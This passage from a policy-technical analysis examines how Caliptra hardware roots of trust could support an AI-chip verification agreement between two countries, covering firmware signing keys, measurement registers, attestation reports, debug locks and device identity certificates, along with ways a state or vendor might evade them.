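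| State | What the chip holds | Consequence for the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | No owner's keys | The first party to reach the chip can install a key |
| Volatile | A code key that disappears when the power goes off | A can install a different key at the next start |
| Locked | A permanent code key, protected by a locking key | The holder of the locking key decides who the owner is |
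| Disabled | A locking key but no code key | Only the vendor's signature counts |

Only the locked state is useful to A and B, and the locking key matters more than the code key. Hillier and Zhang discuss a similar arrangement for cloud customers who rent whole machines. The customer would hold the code key, and the cloud company would keep the locking key so that it could take the machine back. If A gave a treaty body the code key but kept the locking key, A could take back control whenever it liked, so the body would need both keys.

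Hillier and Zhang also mention a third signature, which would let an owner and a tenant both approve firmware alongside the vendor, but they leave it out of this version. If a treaty required the vendor and countries A and B to approve each release, the two countries would have to combine their approvals before the package reached the chip.

The vendor can override the lock. Customers sometimes lose their keys, so the specification lets the vendor remove the owner's keys during a repair by signing a random challenge from the chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, the vendor authenticates with both an ECDSA key and an ML-DSA key. In the example, this override is not very dangerous because A has the chips and only B's vendor has the key. It becomes dangerous when the vendor and the chips are in the same country, as they would be for B's own accelerators. B could then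 remove a foreign or international owner's key and install its own.

Vendors can avoid this. CHIPS Alliance makes the fuse for the recovery key optional, and Hillier and Zhang allow a vendor to let customers turn off the override when locking a chip. But losing the locking key could then make thousands of accelerators impossible to recover.

An uninitialised chip accepts the first owner to claim it, so someone who intercepted a shipment could lock the chips with their own key. A and B might therefore want to install the keys together on delivery. Hillier and Zhang also want the minimum firmware version to return to the vendor's baseline when a chip changes owners. If the minimum were kept in ordinary storage, this reset could let firmware with old flaws run again. A transfer can't reset a burned fuse, so the treaty should rely on the minimum in the fuses.

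The number of transfers is also limited. Each lock or unlock burns one bit, and CHIPS Alliance provides 256 by default, enough for 128 full cycles. After that, the chip can only use the volatile state.

### Who should hold the keys

The Open Compute Project's secure-boot principles call for control to be fully transferable, for instance by replacing a supplier's keys with a customer's. A treaty needs almost the opposite, an arrangement in which no one ever gets complete control. Anyone who can veto a firmware change can also block a security fix, because the chip cannot distinguish a fix from a harmful change.

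The table compares some arrangements for the accelerators in the example. It assumes subsystem mode, with the vendor's signature required on the manifest and the vendor's override turned off. It covers only powers that come from keys. A can also always decline to install an update, because the accelerators are in its own buildings.

| Arrangement | Who can authorise a change | Who can veto it | What could block a security fix |
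|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-key fuse left blank | The vendor alone | The vendor | The vendor does not sign |
| Vendor in B, owner's key with A | The vendor and A together | Either | Either does not sign |
| The same, but B's government directs the vendor | B and A together | Either | B orders the vendor to withhold the fix, or A suspects a trick |
| Treaty body holds the owner's key | The vendor and the body together | Either, but not A alone | The vendor does not sign, or the body's members disagree |
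| A and B share the owner's key and must both sign | The vendor, A and B together | Any of the three | Any of the three does not sign |
| A, B and a neutral state share the owner's key, and any two can sign | The vendor and any two states | The vendor, or any two states | The vendor or two states do not sign |
| Vendor and owner both in one country | That country alone | That country | That country does not sign |

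Leaving the owner's key with A is the simplest arrangement, and it holds up fairly well even if B's government takes control of the vendor. B could order the vendor to sign a version of F that spies on A, and the signature would be genuine, but the firmware would not run until A had signed it too. This protects A only if its review catches the spying code. B might hide that code in an urgent fix, so that A had to choose between a known flaw and a possible back door. B could also order the vendor to stop signing fixes altogether, and A could do nothing about it because it cannot release a fix of its own.

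Giving the owner's key to a treaty body would weaken A's position, because A would have a vote instead of a veto. If the body could act only with A's consent, A would keep its veto, but the arrangement would be much the same as sharing the key. The body makes more sense for B's own accelerators, because both signatures would otherwise come from B and A would have no control over the firmware. That is the normal situation when an American cloud company buys American accelerators, so a reciprocal agreement could not rely on the default arrangement. A could instead hold the owner's key for B's accelerators, but B would be unlikely to let a rival government block security updates in its datacenters.

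Threshold signing divides a private key into shares held by the states, and a chosen number of states can sign together without ever assembling the whole key. The chip needs no changes, because the result looks like any other signature. This would give Caliptra something close to the FlexHEG signing rule. Under a two-of-three rule, no single state outside the vendor's country could block a fix. But B and the neutral state could overrule A, so A would have to trust the neutral state a great deal. The technique is well established for ECDSA but much newer for ML-DSA.

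A cruder alternative to threshold cryptography is to split Caliptra's two owner signatures between the countries. The ROM requires both an ECDSA signature and a post-quantum one from the owner, so A could hold the ECDSA key and B's government the ML-DSA key. Neither could then sign as owner without the other. But each country's veto would depend on a single algorithm, so if someone broke ECDSA, A would lose its veto.

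Whichever arrangement they chose, A and B would have to agree on how long a signer may take to review a fix and whether unpatched accelerators may keep running during the review.

### Signature algorithms fixed in silicon

Everything is signed twice so that an attacker has to break both algorithms to forge a package. The algorithms rely on different mathematics, so a discovery that breaks one may leave the other secure.

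| | ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA-87 | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rests on | Elliptic curves | Structured lattices | A hash function (SHA-256) |
| Vendor keys | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Owner keys | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures per key | No practical limit | No practical limit | 32,768 |
| Size of a signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| Would a large quantum computer break it? | Yes | No known attack does | No known attack does |

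An LMS key can sign only a limited number of times because it is a tree whose leaves are one-time keys, and each signature uses up one leaf. CHIPS Alliance chose a tree of height 15, which has 2^15, or 32,768, leaves. The vendor's 32 trees allow about a million signatures, and the owner's single tree would last more than 600 years at one release a week, so neither is likely to run out. Reusing a leaf is a serious concern, because two signatures from the same leaf can help an attacker forge another.

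ML-DSA is the most recently standardised of the three. NIST, the US standards agency, published it as FIPS 204 in August 2024. Someone could still find a faster way to solve the structured-lattice problems it relies on. Even an attack that fell short of breaking ML-DSA-87 would worry the two countries, because attacks tend to improve and the ROM cannot switch to a stronger method.

ECDSA has a much longer record, but a large enough quantum computer would break it, and a mathematical discovery could defeat it sooner.

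Even if ECDSA were broken, a Caliptra 2.x chip would still have its post-quantum signatures. The LMS signature was optional on 1.x hardware, so a 1.x chip whose vendor left it off relies on ECDSA alone to stop a forged package.

A treaty also has to account for secret attacks. A government that learned how to forge ECDSA signatures might tell nobody, and its rival could not test for an attack it didn't know about. Both countries would therefore be unwise to let their vetoes depend on a single algorithm.

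A firmware update cannot replace a broken signature algorithm in the ROM, because the ROM's checks are built into the chip. The runtime firmware checks the SoC manifest, so an update could in principle add a new algorithm for that check, but the ROM would still use its old algorithms to decide whether to accept the update. If Petrie and Aarne are right that older accelerators stay useful for about three or four years after a new design arrives, the ROM's algorithms have to last at least that long.

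The choice between ML-DSA and LMS is also hard to reverse, because the vendor-key hash that the factory burns into the chip covers either ML-DSA or LMS keys. To switch later, a vendor would probably need to have filled a spare slot with a hash for the other kind of key.

For signing firmware under a treaty, LMS looks like the safer choice. It depends only on a hash function, so advances against lattices or elliptic curves would not affect it. However, the signer must keep track of which leaves have been used. If A and B kept copies of the owner's key at two sites, each site would have to know which leaves the other had used, and restoring an old backup could lead someone to use a leaf twice. A vendor can give each site its own tree, and CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the trees in secure devices in different places, but the owner has only one tree. OpenTitan, the other open-source root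 of trust in the policy proposals, avoids this problem. *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes how it combines ECDSA with SLH-DSA, which also relies on hash functions but does not require the signer to keep count. Caliptra's ROM does not support SLH-DSA for firmware, so A and B would have to keep a careful joint record of every signature they made.

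## How the chip records and reports what it booted

Signatures limit which firmware an accelerator can run, but several releases may have valid signatures at once, and Country A could switch between them. The second condition for a neutral base is therefore that the report shows every firmware change. Caliptra meets this condition well for its own firmware as long as the chip stays powered on. But a full restart erases the record, and the chip sends a report only when asked.

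### The extend operation

Caliptra keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Each holds 384 bits, the length of one SHA-384 hash. Firmware cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means hashing the old value together with a new measurement:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

H is SHA-384, and ‖ appends the measurement to the old value. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes a circuit that copies the old value into the hashing engine and locks that part of the input so firmware cannot change it. The firmware supplies the measurement, and the circuit writes the resulting hash back to the register that held the old value.

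One register can cover any number of firmware changes this way, but nobody can work backwards from its value to the list of measurements. Other software has to keep that list in a log and send it with the report. The verifier starts from zero, extends that value with each log entry in order, and compares the result with the register. If someone has deleted, replaced or reordered an entry, the two values will differ. Country B would therefore notice if Country A edited the log, so the log needs no protection against tampering.

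CHIPS Alliance uses a case with three versions of Caliptra's firmware, called A, B and C, of which B is known to be bad. (In this section a bare letter always means firmware, and the countries are Country A and Country B.) A toy function shows how the record tells their histories apart:

new = (7 × old + m) mod 97

The new value is the remainder when 7 times the old value, plus the measurement m, is divided by 97. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are A = 5, B = 11 and C = 20.

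If the chip runs A, then B, then C, the register goes through these values:

- 7 × 0 + 5 = 5
- 7 × 5 + 11 = 46
- 7 × 46 + 20 = 342, which leaves a remainder of 51

Suppose the chip ran A, B and C, and its operator deleted B from the log. The verifier would replay A and C and get 7 × 5 + 20 = 55, the value the register would hold if the chip had gone straight from A to C. The register would instead hold 51, the result of running A, B and C, so the verifier would know that the log is false.

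The toy function is not secure, because it has only 97 possible values and anyone can solve it backwards. While running, B could extend the register with 71, which would take the value from 46 back to 5. Extending with C would then give 55, as if B had never run. To do the same with SHA-384, an attacker would have to find an input that produces one particular 384-bit hash. That would take about 2^384 guesses, and no known shortcut makes it feasible.

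### Current and cumulative registers

The chip's firmware history matters because datacenter operators like to update firmware without restarting the machine. CHIPS Alliance notes that a flaw in an old version can affect the new one if the chip's memory was not cleared in between. If two chips booted version A and now run version C, but only one ran version B in between, a record of just the first and latest versions would be the same for both.

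Caliptra therefore has two kinds of PCR. A current register starts again from zero at each update, so it describes only what is running now. A cumulative register keeps everything since power-on. The toy function gives these results:

| Versions run, in order | Cumulative register after each step | Current register at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 5, 55 | 20 |
| A, B, C | 5, 46, 51 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 5, 55, 8 | 11 |

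The current register holds 20 whenever C is running, whatever ran before it. Only the cumulative register distinguishes the first two histories. The last two rows contain the same three versions in a different order, so their cumulative values differ too.

There are 32 registers in all:

| Register | Kind | What extends it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Current | ROM | The FMC and the chip's security settings |
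| PCR1 | Cumulative | ROM | The history of PCR0 |
| PCR2 | Current | FMC | The runtime and the manifest it came with |
| PCR3 | Cumulative | FMC | The history of PCR2 |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Not fixed | Runtime | Measurements that other firmware asks it to add |
| PCR31 | Cumulative | ROM and runtime | Measurements that the rest of the SoC submits |

After a single start with no updates, each cumulative register equals the corresponding current register, so a difference between them means there has been an update. PCR3 is the more informative of the two cumulative registers. Live updates cannot change the FMC or the owner's key, so most of what goes into PCR1 is the same each time.

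Firmware can clear a PCR to zero unless earlier code has set a lock bit. CHIPS Alliance's ROM locks PCR0, PCR1 and PCR31 against clearing. PCR3 belongs to the FMC, so the runtime's history is protected from clearing only if the FMC locks PCR3 before the runtime starts. Both countries should check this in the published code, because the rest of the argument about bad versions depends on it.

### Checking that version B has not run

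A verifier wants to know whether B has run on a particular chip since power-on. CHIPS Alliance describes an exchange that works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The accelerator's software passes the number to Caliptra.
2. Caliptra returns the number with a signature, a chain of certificates, and the log. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a key, and some of these also contain measurements. The chain starts with the chip's own identity, which the verifier has to establish separately.
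3. The verifier reads the FMC's certificate, which contains measurements that the ROM took. It rejects the report if they don't match a version it trusts.
4. It reads the runtime's certificate. The FMC measured the runtime before starting it and signed this certificate with its own key. If the measurement is that of B, then B is running now and the verifier rejects the report.
5. If A or C is running, the verifier can trust it to read PCR3 correctly. The runtime puts the value of PCR3 into a certificate for one last key, the reporting key.
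6. The verifier replays the log, confirms that the result equals PCR3, and looks for B among the entries.
7. It checks the reporting key's signature on the random number. Caliptra lets this key sign only while the measurements in its certificate match the chip's present state, so the signature shows that the report is new.

Without the random number, Country A could save a clean report one week and send it again the next, when the accelerator was running something else.

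B cannot impersonate C in step 4, because the two versions have different keys and the FMC never gives either of them the secret from which it derives those keys. B could sign a false statement about PCR3, but only with a key whose certificate identifies the signer as B.

B could still alter the measurements of other firmware in Caliptra's working memory, and the altered measurements would remain after B stopped running. B could not erase its own entry from PCR3, because the FMC had extended the register before B ran. It also could not change how C behaves. CHIPS Alliance requires each new runtime to treat whatever it finds in memory as possibly malicious.

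Suppose on Monday Country A loads firmware B for an hour, uses its flaw to overwrite the stored measurement of the accelerator's main firmware, and then updates to firmware C. On Tuesday Country B asks for a report, which shows that firmware C is running and that firmware B ran earlier. Country B cannot recover the original measurement, but it knows not to trust the stored one. It would have to ask for a full restart and a new report, and count the time since firmware B started as unverified.

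PCR31 can limit the damage a little. It is a hardware register, so it still reflects any measurements the SoC submitted before firmware B started, and Country B can compare it with the SoC's own log. But firmware B could mishandle measurements submitted while it was running.

CHIPS Alliance also describes a more direct way for Caliptra to report its registers, using a hardware function that hashes all 32 PCRs together with a random number and signs the result. The circuit reads the registers itself, so the runtime cannot substitute false values. Each hash can be signed only once.

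The reporting key depends on the chip's firmware history as well as its current firmware. A chip that went from firmware A to B to C has a different reporting key from one that booted straight into C. If operators have tied stored secrets to the old key, a restart makes those secrets unreadable unless the operators prepare for the new key in advance.

### Following changes to F

PCR2 and PCR3 cover Caliptra's own runtime. The agreement is about F, the accelerator's main firmware, which Caliptra tracks slightly differently. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to keep, for each SoC component, a cumulative measurement and a counter that goes up whenever the component reloads or restarts. The verifier also receives a log of firmware changes, each marked with the counter's value at the time. The log leaves out restarts that don't change the firmware, so the verifier fills them in from the counter.

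In the specification's example, a component starts with version A at count 0, restarts once, changes to version B at count 2, and restarts twice more. The log contains only two entries, A at 0 and B at 2, and the counter is at 4. The verifier can use the log and the counter to reconstruct the sequence A, A, B, B, B and calculate the expected cumulative measurement.

Country A might replace F with an altered version overnight and put F back before morning. The counter would stand at 2. If Country A left the altered version out of the log, Country B would assume that F had restarted twice. In the toy function, with F = 5 and the altered version = 11, Country B would expect 91, the result for F, F, F, but the report would contain 36, the result for F, altered, F.

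This evidence is weaker than PCR3 in two ways. The histories are in working memory, so Country B has to check PCR3 to confirm that no bad version of Caliptra's runtime could have changed them. They are also only as reliable as the code that submits the measurements, which in passive mode is the vendor's own boot code.

### Security settings in the report

A chip can run the right firmware and still be unsafe, for instance if someone has turned off its rollback protection. The ROM therefore extends PCR0 and PCR1 with the chip's security settings before it adds the measurement of the FMC. It also puts the settings in the FMC's certificate, partly as readable fields and partly inside a hash.

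| Setting | Form in the FMC's certificate | What Country B should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Debug state | Warning flag if unlocked, and in the hash | No flag |
| Lifecycle state | Warning flag if the chip is not yet in production, and in the hash | No flag |
| Firmware's security version and the chip's minimum | Readable numbers | Both at or above the agreed level |
| Whether rollback protection is off | In the hash | On |
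| Hash of the vendor's keys, and which keys are active | In the hash | The agreed vendor keys, none of them stolen |
| Hash of the owner's keys, and whether it came from fuses | In the hash | The agreed owner, from fuses |

To check the settings inside the hash, Country B has to compute the hash that a correctly configured accelerator would produce and compare it with the reported one. If the two differ, Country B can often find out why, because the yes-or-no settings and key positions allow only a few thousand combinations, which a computer can try almost instantly. Country B could not guess an unfamiliar owner's key this way, so Country A would have to disclose it.

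Later firmware cannot misreport these settings undetected. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM derives the FMC's keys partly from the value in PCR0, and the runtime's keys depend on the FMC's. Turning off rollback protection on an accelerator therefore changes both sets of keys.

### Debugging and the chip's secrets

To diagnose a faulty chip, engineers use a debug port, which lets them stop the processor, read its memory and change its registers. The same access would let Country A defeat almost any check, so the port is normally locked.

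The chip's lifecycle state determines how much access is allowed. A new chip is *unprovisioned*, meaning its fuses are blank. It moves to *manufacturing* while the factory burns in its secrets, and then to *production* for its working life. CHIPS Alliance requires that, in subsystem mode, hardware change the state without involving firmware. A chip can also reach an end-of-life state, in which Caliptra never starts.

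Unlocking a production chip for debugging erases its working copy of its secrets. Under the CHIPS Alliance specification, the hardware first clears the unique device secret, the owner's added secret and the store of keys, and replaces them with publicly known debug values. The device secret's debug value is a string of ones by default. The firmware may open the debug port only after this replacement. The real secrets are still in the fuses, but the specification requires the chip to block all access to Caliptra's fuses while the port is open.

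An unlocked accelerator therefore can't sign a report with its real keys. Country B would see a failed or missing report, which is safer than relying on an unlocked chip to report that it is unlocked. Country A has to restart the chip from cold to lock the port again. The restart restores the real secrets, and the accelerator can produce valid reports again. It also clears the PCRs, so the next report does not show that anyone had opened the port.

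In subsystem mode, a signature grants permission to unlock a production chip. CHIPS Alliance defines up to eight levels of access, each with its own pair of public keys. The chip's fuses store a hash of each pair.

1. Someone with access to the chip requests a level of access at a reset.
2. The ROM answers with the chip's identifier and a 48-byte random number.
3. The holder of the keys for that level signs the identifier, the random number and the level, once with ECDSA and once with ML-DSA.
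4. The ROM compares the keys with the hash in the fuses and verifies both signatures. If everything matches, it allows the requested level.

The vendor would normally hold the debug keys, because it prepares the fuses. Country A would then need the vendor's approval to unlock an accelerator, and the vendor would need Country A's help to get access to one. Each approval works for one chip and one random number, so unlocking 100 accelerators takes 100 approvals. Country B could ask the vendor for a list of approvals and compare it with the times when accelerators failed to report. The list would be worthless if Country A had stolen the debug keys, so they need as much protection as the keys that sign firmware.

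Chips in the manufacturing state have a simpler lock, a 256-bit password whose hash is stored in the fuses. Country B should reject any accelerator that reports this state, since a finished product should not be in it.

In passive mode, the vendor's circuits control the debug state and who may change it. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to clear its secrets whenever the wider SoC enters a debug state, but a vendor can map debug levels to its own policies. Country B would need to know whether the vendor has left any way to debug the processor that runs F without causing Caliptra to clear its secrets.

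### What a cold restart erases

Caliptra loses all its working state in a cold restart, when the power goes off and on again. All 32 PCRs start again at zero. A warm restart resets the processor but leaves the power on, and the chip keeps its keys, firmware and measurements.

This lets Country A cheat. It could turn off an accelerator, start it with a different validly signed firmware version, and use it for a forbidden training run. It could then turn the accelerator off again, start F, and answer Country B's next request. Every statement in the report would be true, but the report would cover only the time since the last cold start.

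Country B would have to keep the longer history itself, by storing every report and requesting new ones often. The random checks with short deadlines that Baker and colleagues suggest would help. Suppose Country B checks each accelerator once a day on average. A forbidden one-hour run on a single accelerator would have about a 96% chance of escaping detection, since e^(−1/24) ≈ 0.96. With 100 accelerators, the chance that none is checked during that hour is e^(−100/24), or less than 2%. For large training runs, which may occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, the chance is practically zero.

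Knowing when a restart had happened would also help Country B. A chip that boots the same versions of everything has the same register values each time, so two matching reports could come from one long session or from two sessions with a forbidden one in between. F could solve this by drawing a random number whenever it starts, extending one of the spare registers with it, and deleting the number. The register's value would stay the same until the power went off, and Country A could not recreate it afterwards, so two reports with the same value would come from the same session.

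Accelerators also restart for repairs and power cuts, so a restart does not prove cheating. But if Country B could see every restart, it could ask about suspicious patterns, such as several hundred neighbouring accelerators restarting together twice in a week.

### When a chip does not report

Caliptra only answers requests and does not raise an alarm when something changes. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*, the runtime waits for a command in the mailbox, carries it out, writes the answer and goes back to sleep. Country A may welcome this, because a chip that only answers requests is less likely to leak secrets to a foreign government. But Country B's requests and the chip's answers both pass through systems that Country A runs, and Country A can fail to deliver them.

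A chip may also be unable to report for innocent reasons. The runtime disables attestation if it detects that a reset interrupted an operation, because its records may be corrupt. A warm restart at the wrong moment during startup can leave Caliptra unusable until the next cold restart. If the SoC submits more than eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware has loaded, attestation has to stay off until the next cold restart.

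Country A could cause any of these faults on purpose. The usual fix is a cold restart, which also clears the record that Country B wanted to see. An operator could therefore run unapproved firmware, trigger a fault, restart the accelerator and claim the fault was accidental.

The accelerator may keep working after Caliptra fails. CHIPS Alliance does not require the rest of the SoC to respond immediately to a fatal error in Caliptra after startup, because some operators would find a reboot too disruptive. Country A might therefore have accelerators that can still train models but can't report on themselves.

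Someone could also permanently stop a chip from reporting. CHIPS Alliance includes a command in Caliptra that overwrites the device secret in the fuses, which is useful when a company retires a chip. The chip then loses the identity that the vendor certified. The vendor has to restrict who can use this command, and the two countries would want to agree on that restriction before delivery.

Country B can't treat every accelerator that isn't reporting as a violation, but it can't ignore them either. If 1% of Country A's 10,000 accelerators weren't reporting at any given time, 100 would be unmonitored. The agreement would need to limit how long an accelerator may go without reporting before Country A has to disconnect it or show it to an inspector.

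## How a verifier knows the report comes from a real chip

The third condition for a neutral base is that the vendor cannot forge reports. A new chip with Caliptra does not meet it, because the vendor could have copied the chip's secret or could certify a chip that doesn't exist. But the owner can burn a new secret into the chip after delivery. If Countries A and B did this together and registered the result, copies of the old secret and false certificates would become useless. The protection would then depend on the chip's random number generator, part of which the vendor supplies.

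### From one secret to many keys

Caliptra uses a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) to recalculate its private keys from a single secret at every cold start, rather than storing them permanently. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes the same first step for Android devices, in which the ROM reads a secret from the chip's fuses and then blocks all access to it until the next boot.

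The calculation relies on HMAC, a kind of hash that takes a secret key as well as an input. Only someone who has both can calculate the output, and the output does not reveal the key. In DICE, each output becomes the key for the next HMAC. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* calls these outputs compound device identifiers, because each represents a combination of hardware and software. They are secret, and the chip generates its key pairs from them.

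In the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance, a cold start goes like this:

1. The fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit random number, the UDS seed. A circuit decrypts it with a key built into the hardware. The result is the unique device secret (UDS), which goes into a protected key store. The ROM can tell other circuits to use the UDS but cannot read it.
2. The ROM combines the UDS with a fixed label to get the first compound identifier, and erases the UDS. From this identifier it generates the IDevID, the chip's permanent identity key.
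3. The ROM mixes in *field entropy*, random data that the owner can burn into separate fuses, and generates the LDevID, the chip's second identity key. It signs a certificate for the LDevID with the IDevID's private key and then erases that private key.
4. After checking the firmware package, the ROM mixes in the value of PCR0, which covers the FMC and the security settings, and generates the FMC's key. It certifies this key with the LDevID's private key, which it also erases.
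5. The FMC mixes in the hash of the runtime, generates the runtime's key and certifies it.

Leaving out the labels, the chain of secrets is:

- S₁ = HMAC(UDS)
- S₂ = HMAC(S₁, field entropy)
- S₃ = HMAC(S₂, PCR0)
- S₄ = HMAC(S₃, hash of the runtime)

A different FMC therefore changes S₃, S₄ and the keys derived from them, but not the two identity keys. The ROM erases the UDS and the private halves of both identity keys before any replaceable code runs, which protects the identity keys even from the vendor's own firmware. A malicious FMC with genuine signatures could misuse its own key but could not steal the IDevID.

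### The chain of certificates

The verifier cannot see any of these secrets. It sees a chain of certificates, each signed with the key above it.

| Key | What it depends on | What changes it | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | UDS | Nothing, in normal use | The vendor's provisioning CA |
| LDevID | The above and field entropy | The owner burns new field entropy | The IDevID |
| FMC key | The above, the FMC and the security settings | A different FMC, vendor key, owner key or setting | The LDevID |
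| Runtime key | The above and the runtime | A different runtime | The FMC key |
| Reporting key | The above and the measurements the runtime holds | A change to those measurements | The runtime key |

B starts from the vendor's root certificate, which it must have obtained reliably, and follows the chain of certificates down to the key that signed the report. The chain is shorter for the signed summary of all 32 PCRs. In CHIPS Alliance's design, the chip signs the ML-DSA version of that summary with the FMC's key. Caliptra 2.x chips have both an ECDSA key and an ML-DSA key at each of these levels, and B should check both.

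Caliptra itself issues every certificate below the IDevID's. The vendor's certificate authority, called the provisioning CA, issues the IDevID certificate from a secure signing machine connected to the production line. The chip sends this machine a certificate request containing the new public key and receives a signed certificate back. CHIPS Alliance requires the certificate to expire on 31 December 9999, so in practice it lasts for the life of the chip.

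The whole chain therefore depends on the vendor's statement that a certain public key belongs to a genuine chip. B can verify mathematically that the vendor made this statement, but not that it is true.

### Copied secrets and false certificates

Suppose the vendor kept a list of the device secrets it put into its chips, and B's government obtained the entry for accelerator 17. B's engineers could then repeat the DICE steps on a laptop and get the same private keys as the chip, because the labels are in the published ROM code, the firmware hashes are public, and the field entropy is blank if nobody has burned any. With those keys, they could choose any measurements, sign a report that accelerator 17 had run an altered version of F, and attach the genuine IDevID certificate. A could not show from the signatures that the report was false.

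A stolen seed might not be enough, because the fuses store it encrypted. CHIPS Alliance lets a vendor use one decryption key for a whole class of chips, and the vendor would know that key. CHIPS Alliance prefers a key derived from tiny physical differences between individual chips. With such a key, a thief would also have to learn the physical value for accelerator 17.

A vendor can use a false certificate to forge reports without knowing any chip's secret. It generates a key pair on an ordinary computer and has its provisioning CA sign a certificate that describes the public key as an IDevID. On the same computer, it can then generate an LDevID, an FMC key and a runtime key, certify each one, and sign reports for a chip that was never made. Caliptra's hardware can't prevent this, because no Caliptra chip is involved. Real chips don't check the vendor's certificates either. Caliptra never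 uses its own IDevID certificate, which is there for verifiers.

An outsider could also intercept a chip's certificate request on the production line and substitute another key. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 alone does not prevent this. Version 2.0 chips add an HMAC to the request, calculated with a secret that the chip and the vendor share. This stops a dishonest worker at a contract factory who doesn't have the secret, but not the vendor, because anyone who can check an HMAC can also produce one.

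*Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), a draft internet standard, has the same limitation. It defines how to attach evidence to a certificate request, for example that the private key is inside a hardware security module. A certificate authority could use this evidence to reject software keys, but a dishonest authority could ignore it.

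CHIPS Alliance argues that vendors have good reasons to protect the identity chain because they use it themselves for repairs and for confidential computing, in which customers run private work on machines they don't own. The argument is fair for vendors acting commercially, but it doesn't help A if B's government can secretly order the vendor to issue a certificate.

### Three ways to make the seed

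Whether the vendor can copy a device secret depends on how the factory generated the seed. CHIPS Alliance allows three methods in subsystem mode:

| Source of the seed | Can the vendor keep a copy? | Can the vendor certify a software key? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own random number generator | No, if the generator is sound | Yes |
| A machine outside the chip | Yes | Yes |
| The chip's generator mixed with a value from the factory | No, if the generator is sound | Yes |

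In the first method, the factory sets a bit to request a new seed. Caliptra's ROM confirms that the chip is still in the manufacturing state, takes 512 bits from the random number generator and writes them to the fuses, so the seed never has to leave the chip. Mixing in a factory value helps protect against a weak generator. For a treaty, this protection would be better if someone other than the vendor supplied that value, because the vendor would otherwise know one of the two inputs.

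Generating secrets on the chip prevents the vendor from copying them, but the vendor could still use its provisioning CA to certify any number of chips that don't exist.

The ROM's method is also unavailable in passive mode, where the factory puts the secret into the fuses by whatever process the vendor has set up. Even in subsystem mode, A or B would find it hard to learn afterwards which method the vendor used, because none of the fields that CHIPS Alliance requires in an IDevID certificate records it. They would need inspectors in the factory, or would have to assume that copies of the secret exist.

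### Making false certificates visible

Websites have had the same problem with certificate authorities, any of which could issue a false certificate for a bank. The main remedy is certificate transparency, in which authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs that nobody can edit without detection. Major browsers reject a certificate without proof that it was logged, and a bank can search the logs for certificates it didn't request.

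A small version of this would work for accelerators. Before shipping, the vendor would give both countries the 10,000 IDevID certificates for A's order, and the agreement would recognise no others. If B later produced a report from a 10,001st accelerator, A could show that its certificate was not on the list. If the vendor had listed a software key in place of a real chip's key, one of the delivered accelerators could not sign with a listed key, and a test on arrival would reveal the substitution.

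The list would not reveal copied secrets, because a forger with the UDS of accelerator 17 would use the certificate that is already on the list. A treaty that relied on the factory identity alone would therefore need both a log and on-chip generation of the UDS.

### A second secret after delivery

Caliptra's engineers want to be able to recover from a leak, but the IDevID cannot be replaced. CHIPS Alliance therefore wants owners to rely on it as little as possible after delivery and to use the LDevID instead. Each chip has two 16-byte slots for field entropy (although the ROM's command for erasing secrets has flags for four). When the owner burns entropy into a slot, the chip has a new LDevID from the next restart. Somebody who copied the UDS at the factory cannot calculate the new key, because the 16 random bytes have 2^128 possible values.

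OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a similar division between a creator identity, which the chip receives during manufacture, and an owner identity, which it generates when ownership changes.

Field entropy is optional in Caliptra. If the fuses are blank, the chip still produces an LDevID, but it is no safer than the IDevID. The main specification requires the SoC to accept an outside value for the new secret and says the SoC should mix it with random output from the chip. The command in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* instead takes only a slot number and an authorisation code, so the randomness presumably all comes from the chip. That command is irreversible. It is also optional, so the two countries would have to make sure that the vendor had included it.

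CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that this protection has limits, the most important of which concerns the first registration. The IDevID signs the new LDevID's certificate, but an attacker who has copied the UDS can sign such certificates too. If the owner registers the chip over a network, the attacker could intercept the exchange and register a forged LDevID under the chip's name. The owner therefore needs other evidence that it is talking to the chip, and connecting to it by a short cable is probably the best. Once the LDevID is registered, the owner should refuse any other LDevID for that chip, even one with a valid IDevID signature, unless the chip goes through registration again.

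Repairs are another gap. If a faulty accelerator goes back to the vendor with its field entropy in place, someone there might read both secrets. A and B could burn the other slot when the chip returns, but they can do that only once. If 5% of the accelerators went back each year, about 140 of the 10,000 would have gone back at least twice after four years and would have no unused slot. Repairing faulty accelerators on site under supervision, or scrapping them, might be simpler.

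There is also no general service for cancelling an LDevID's certificate. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the certificates they accept, or to cancel a certificate higher up the chain.

### An authority that isn't the vendor's

After registration, the owner can also stop relying on the vendor's certificates by having its own certificate authority endorse the IDevID, the LDevID or the FMC's key directly. Caliptra's main specification does not explain how to set this up, but a draft Open Compute Project standard on device identity covers part of the process.

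Under the draft, an operator still has to trust the vendor's certificates when it issues its own, though it can also use other evidence at that point, such as a supervised delivery. A later break-in at the vendor's certificate authority does not affect chips the operator has already certified.

The draft also fixes a weakness in ordinary certificate requests, which show that the sender holds a private key but not that the key is in a particular device. In the new format, the device puts the request in a signed envelope with a random number from the requester. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies this to Caliptra, using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware. The owner first checks the chip under the vendor's certificate, then requests an envelope for the LDevID. The runtime signs the envelope. If the owner is satisfied, it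 issues a certificate and installs it on the chip.

The certificates go in separate slots:

| Slot | Holder | Can it be changed after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vendor | No |
| 1 | Unused | Reserved for later |
| 2 | Owner | Yes, with the owner's authorisation |
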